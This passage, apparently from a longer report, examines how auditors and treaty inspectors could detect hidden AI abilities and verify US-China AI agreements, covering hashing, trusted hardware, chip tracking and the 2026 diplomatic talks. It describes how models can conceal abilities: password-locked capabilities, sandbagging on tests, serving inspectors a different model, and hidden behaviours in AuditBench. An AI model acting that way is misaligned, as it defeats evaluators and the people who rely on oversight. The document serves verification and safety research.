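Newer experiments make the case for white-box tools less clear. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they did not disclose when asked. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box ones, especially other AI models that wrote varied prompts. In the auditing game, by contrast, probes found signs of deception in Cedar that its replies did not show. Both results can be right, because varied questions work well when a behaviour affects many conversations, whereas a good imitation of a weaker model leaves little evidence in the replies.

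AuditBench also compared tools, not the best results auditors could achieve with each level of access. Auditors with white-box access can still ask questions, so the extra access can't make an audit worse unless they use it badly. White-box access doesn't provide certainty either. Mahran points out that if a probe fails to separate the internal states that would reveal an ability, it can't prove the ability is absent.

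Outside auditors still depend on developers for access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this access is often limited to a black-box API. A commercial rival is much less likely than an independent auditor to get more, since the developer has good reason to refuse.

### Could ordinary use expose a hidden ability?

Hiding an ability has drawbacks that the theorems leave out. A company can't charge customers for an ability they never see. If it sells the ability to a few of them, any one could leak the password or show someone the results. Signatures reduce this risk in theory, because a person who sees one signed request can't produce another. But the developer can't take back the evidence once somebody publishes a strong answer that ordinary users can't get.

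A widely used model that hides an ability also has to hide it in far more situations than any tester would try. If the ability showed in one conversation in 10 million, a service with a billion conversations a day would reveal it about 100 times daily. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. Someone would still have to recognise an unusually good answer as evidence of a hidden ability rather than of luck or an update.

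Wide use is much less likely to reveal an ability that is unlocked by a secret password. Even a billion random guesses a day for a year would have about one chance in 260,000 of hitting a 12-letter password, and ordinary users don't type random letters. A government that kept an ability for its own staff would also avoid most of the commercial costs and have fewer people to watch for leaks. A developer can do the same with a separate model that outsiders never reach.

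The evidence that ordinary use would expose a hidden ability is therefore mostly indirect. Some backdoors respond to words other than their intended triggers, which suggests that concealment is often imperfect. But AuditBench found that some training methods made hidden behaviour much harder to uncover, so a determined developer could probably hide an ability better than the average experiment did. The closest real case, Claude Fable 5's weakened answers about AI development, doesn't show whether users would have noticed, because Anthropic disclosed the policy before they had much chance to discover it.

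## What could such tests contribute to verifying an international AI agreement?

The United States and China have no agreement that limits the capabilities of their AI models. Researchers have proposed several, and each would need a way to detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as anything that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. They assume that the violator could be a government with a large budget, which could order its companies to help hide the violation.

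Black-box tests are appealing for verification because inspectors can run them from their own country, without entering a data centre or seeing the weights. A treaty would still have to guarantee inspectors accounts, since Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China. How much the inspectors could learn depends on what the parties have promised.

| Promise | What a violation looks like through an API | How a cheat escapes |
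|---|---|---|
| A deployed model refuses certain requests | The model gives a harmful answer | Refuse the inspectors and help selected users |
| No deployed model passes a capability threshold | The model scores above the threshold | Train the model to do badly on tests, or offer a weaker version |
| The model tested is the one in use | Replies or scores differ from those in the test | Send inspectors' requests to the tested model and other requests elsewhere |
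| No undisclosed model exists | Nothing | Never connect the model to a public service |
| No training run exceeded a limit | At most, a model seems unexpectedly large or able | Keep the large model private and release a smaller one distilled from it |

### What questioning could check

Rules about what a model must refuse are the easiest to check. If a treaty requires deployed models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, one detailed and correct answer proves that a service broke the rule. The accused government could claim that the inspectors invented the answer, so the treaty could require services to digitally sign every reply.

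No safeguard works every time, so the treaty would also need to set a permitted failure rate. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer per 1,000 forbidden requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, a service exactly at the limit would give five or more harmful answers only about 0.4% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a violation. A clean result would be less informative, because a service with twice the permitted rate would give no harmful answers about 14% of the time. A promise about refusals means little for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

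A capability threshold gives developers a reason to sandbag, since a high score could get a model banned. A score well above the threshold on a held-out test would still be convincing evidence that the model exceeds it, but a score below the threshold would show only that the inspectors had not elicited stronger performance.

The treaty would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score limit. Otherwise, a model could comply with the treaty under a small token budget and break it under a larger one. The parties would also have to agree on who writes the questions. If both governments approved them in advance, either could pass them to its developers, who could train a model to fail them. If only the inspectors saw them, the government being inspected could dispute whether they were fair.

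Questioning one model cannot show that another does not exist. In March 2026, a foreign inspector testing the public Claude models would have found no sign of Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's staff already had access to it.

Training limits are nearly as hard to check from outside. A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. An inspector with only an API can estimate size very roughly. Li's interval for GPT-5.5 was so wide that the estimate of *C* would vary tenfold even if the inspector knew *D* exactly. It also covers total weights, not the number used for each token. Nor does the formula cover the later reinforcement learning, which can take a great deal of computation too.

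### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A test is of little use if the developer gives inspectors one model and serves another to everyone else. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model after outside evaluators have tested it and before customers receive it. Fingerprinting can catch some substitutions, but it fails if the developer recognises the inspectors' accounts and serves those accounts the tested model.

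Cryptography offers a stronger check, which starts with a commitment to the weights. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often only 256 bits long. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and with a good hash function nobody can find two files that produce the same one. Before the test, the developer publishes

c = H(w ‖ s ‖ r)

where H is the hash function, *w* is the weights, *s* is the software that runs them, *r* is a random string, and ‖ means joining the files end to end. The developer can no longer switch to other weights without changing *c*. Outsiders cannot work out the weights from *c*, and the random string stops them from checking guesses about which files produced it. The software has to be part of the commitment because the same weights can behave differently with another system prompt or filter.

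The commitment doesn't show what the model can do, or that anyone uses it. To establish its score, the two sides run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the computer's owner. Both sides first inspect the test program. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, and the inspectors supply encrypted questions. The processor runs only the approved program and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. It also recalculates *c* from the files it used and signs everything with a private key, *k*, stored in the chip:

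certificate = Sign_k(c, test, score)

Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the certificate came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

The servers that answer customers' requests must then produce certificates too. If *c* is the same in both places, customers are getting the model that the inspectors tested. Inspectors would need certificates from every server, or from servers they chose at random, because a developer could otherwise certify a few machines and run a different model on the rest.

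Inspectors could make a commitment of their own by publishing a hash of the question set before the test and the questions afterwards. This would let them prove that they had not changed the questions after seeing the answers.

Comparing hashes shows only whether two models are identical, and even a routine update changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping tamper-resistant records of every change to a model, which could show that the deployed version differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small change can have a large effect, as when fine-tuning on one example unlocked hidden programming skills.

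### How secure is the hardware?

Scher and Thiergart considered this way of matching models "mostly solved in principle". They were less confident about existing chips. When they wrote in November 2024, Nvidia's protected mode for its H100 processors worked on only one processor at a time. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 1 trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them.

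Nvidia had also not designed the protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks. This is a serious weakness under a treaty, because a government that controls a data centre can take its chips apart. If it extracted a private key, it could sign a certificate for any model and any score. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the technology for matching models would take one to four years to develop. They did not know whether existing chips could ever be secure enough or countries would need new ones.

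Some of the method already works between organisations that trust each other reasonably well. In a demonstration described in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how all sides could inspect the code for a test of an AI system. Anthropic took part willingly, so the demonstration is good evidence that the procedure is practical, but not that it could withstand a hostile government.

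Without secure hardware, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff during the test, or both sides could use a data centre they trust. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to ensure the right model reaches such a data centre. They also suggest repeating the test through the public API and comparing the results. Suppose a model solved 40% of 1,000 held-out tasks in the supervised test. If the inspectors gave the deployed model another 1,000 tasks of the same kind, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. They would easily notice a 10-point improvement but could miss a 2-point one. This comparison is probably the most direct use for black-box tests in a treaty, although it works only if the developer can't tell which accounts belong to inspectors.

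### A genuine model can still hide its ability

Matching hashes would not expose a password-locked model. It has the same weights with or without the password, so it could fail the test in protected hardware, receive a valid certificate and then show its full ability to users who have the password.

Scher and Thiergart separate the security of a test from its effectiveness. They see security as a set of fairly narrow engineering problems, and effectiveness as a long-term scientific problem. For sufficiently advanced AI, they think it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out a model's full ability.

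Inspectors would have a better chance if they could fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity. Protected hardware could allow this in principle, but the parties would have to agree in advance on what code the inspectors could run and what they could learn from it. Scher and Thiergart also propose an "evaluations bot", an AI system that the two governments would build together. It would have direct access to the weights, carry out repeated experiments and report only the conclusion. Both sides would have to trust the bot, which could make mistakes or have hidden behaviour.

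### Tracking the computers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), tests of a model's behaviour are one part of a larger scheme. The inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code a country has used, so that they know what to test. This means checking that the country has described its declared computing honestly, and that it has no undeclared computing large enough to matter. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification:

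| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Detailed records of what each chip ran | A country may distrust the chips' supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of how much computing took place | The analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
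| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the other side's consent | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The monitoring devices help inspectors verify training limits by letting them account for a data centre's computing time. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours, which an unmonitored data centre with 100,000 chips could complete in about 29 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of the data centre's time, a forbidden run using the remaining 5% would take about 19 months. But ten such data centres working together, using only their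 unexplained time, could finish in about two months, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time across the whole country.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how inspectors could check a data centre's declared work. The data centre keeps a hash of every output. Thousands of times a day, the inspectors choose an output, and the operator sends the weights and other files behind it to a secure audit room inside the data centre. Each side's computers then use those files to check that the calculation was allowed. If 0.1% of the declared outputs were false, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

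Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give a slightly different answer, so inspectors need to distinguish this noise from cheating. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control the noise. The audits also can't reveal work on chips the inspectors don't know about.

A treaty could instead make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. At 4 bytes per token, a connection of 1 megabyte a second could carry about 250,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for answering customers. But chips that train a model together must also share updates to its weights. For a model with 1 trillion two-byte weights, sending one full update over that connection would take about 23 days. Compressing the updates or sharing them less often would weaken this limit, and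 developers are getting better at training across separate data centres.

Scher and Thiergart would look for undeclared computing by tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or they could check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to servers in known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so if a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Someone cheating could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer without stealing the chip's private key.

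Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty built around this kind of tracking. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, but lets people keep using current models. Because the parties would not trust one another, the proposal relies heavily on monitoring chips and how they are used. It would restrict development before anyone had a dangerous model to test.

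Chinese and Western researchers have also begun working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These seem to correspond roughly to supervision by people, cryptographic or mathematical evidence, and monitoring of chips and data centres. Black-box tests would fit most naturally under oversight, while certificates from protected hardware would combine proof and infrastructure. The paper stresses that the mechanisms are at different stages of development and need more research and testing.

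### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblowers and interviews require no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up programmes for both in less than a year. They propose guaranteeing asylum to people who report violations and interviewing staff in neutral places. These methods can also uncover violations that are hard to define technically, such as a company ignoring a vague safety commitment.

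The value of whistleblowers depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. If each of 200 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 98%. With 20 people, it would be 33%. A government could lower the chance further by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families.

A whistleblower could also make black-box tests much more effective. Inspectors have almost no chance of guessing a 12-letter password that unlocks a hidden ability, but an employee could tell them the password. The inspectors could then enter it through an ordinary account and record how the model's answers change.

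Intelligence agencies can look for undisclosed models without the other country's permission. Scher and Thiergart expect powerful AI to have visible effects if a country uses it widely in its economy or armed forces. They warn that two important uses, developing better AI and cyber operations, may be much harder to detect. They also suggest agencies could question deployed models and use research such as Carlini and colleagues' work on inferring a closed model's properties. Even a rough estimate could be useful, because the agency would combine it with other evidence.

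Combining several sources improves the chance of detecting a violation but also produces more false alarms. If six independent sources each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 95% of the time. If each also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, an honest country would face at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. The treaty would therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone treated it as proof.

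### Why countries resist inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how concern about secrets can block verification. It bans biological weapons but has no standing system of international inspections. According to an article in War on the Rocks, negotiations to add one failed partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector may have to study a factory closely to know what it is for. That could expose valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

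AI data centres pose a similar problem. The same chips can be used to run a model for customers or to train a forbidden one, and the most direct way to tell which is happening is to examine the code and weights. These secrets may be even more valuable than those in a vaccine factory, because someone who copies a model's weights can run it as soon as they have enough chips, while someone who learns how a factory works still has to build one.

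Large-scale AI training needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, and these physical requirements make it easier to inspect. Arms inspectors have also relied on physical evidence. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, describes how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles watched trucks leaving a Soviet factory to check that none carried a banned missile.

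The inspector could also be a computer program. Lawfare argues that people may remember whatever they see, while code can process secret data and keep or send only the agreed result. Both countries can read the code in advance. This is an advantage over a factory tour, but the countries would also have to trust the hardware that runs the code.

In another respect, AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because a country can send a model's weights over a network. Counting chips would help inspectors detect large training runs, but a country that already had a forbidden model could store it on a few drives and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

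### US-China talks since September 2026

The US and Chinese governments have not yet discussed inspections in their talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in May Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue on AI but did not formally establish one. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless.

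On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue that month, under their trade consultations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *Urgent* (2026), a brief notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, says the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

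On November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks most relevant to outside testing, although comparing testing methods is very different from letting a rival test one's models. The governments would also have to avoid sharing the questions from their held-out tests.

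Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could slow innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Public APIs could not help check this promise, because they only show how a commercial model answers questions, and the promise concerns how armed forces make decisions.

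By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Competition over chips could complicate any later agreement. On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls can make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own supply. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track two supply chains, one of them entirely inside a country they are supposed to monitor.

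### How much verification is enough?

Some supporters of limited measures want agreements that would need little or no verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. A country that breaks its promise to report an incident may cause harm, but the other country hasn't given up any capabilities in return for that promise.

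Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted by Lim and Kok, makes a similar case for the incident channel, arguing that the countries can recognise shared vulnerabilities without first trusting each other's strategic intentions. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the governments would use it effectively. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

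The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends sharing research on AI tests and safeguards. It argues that either country could make the next breakthrough, and that China has useful experience requiring companies to register and test their models. Sharing this research could help each country test its own models better, even if neither could inspect the other's.

Others believe that countries could verify real limits on AI development with fairly simple methods. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors in laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can limit advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a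 group led by researchers at Oxford, takes a middle position. It concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technical advances, but some would require new hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked.

The inspections AI Frontiers proposes are technically simple but politically demanding. Foreign inspectors would work beside a company's staff and question them about their research, the kind of access that governments and companies resisted in the negotiations over biological weapons. If a country refused inspections, its rival would have to rely more on intelligence, chip monitoring and whatever it could learn through an API.

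Supporters of stronger technical measures want to reduce this intrusion and the need for trust. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders check those records without learning the model's weights. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for technical verification alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Baker and colleagues are optimistic that all six of their layers could eventually work, but warn that cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

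Simple methods work better if a violation must be large and involve many people. A training run that occupies 100,000 chips for a month would be hard to hide from resident inspectors, even if they had no special hardware. Simple methods are much weaker against a country that secretly improves an existing model or runs a forbidden one in a small military facility. An agreement that covered those cases would need better tools than either country has now.

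Those tools will take years to develop, which is a reason to start before governments agree on a treaty. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways of pacing automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. US and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar AI experiment could begin with an old open-weight model, which would expose no secrets. Each country could hide an ability in its own copy, and the other could try to find it, first through an API and then with the weights.
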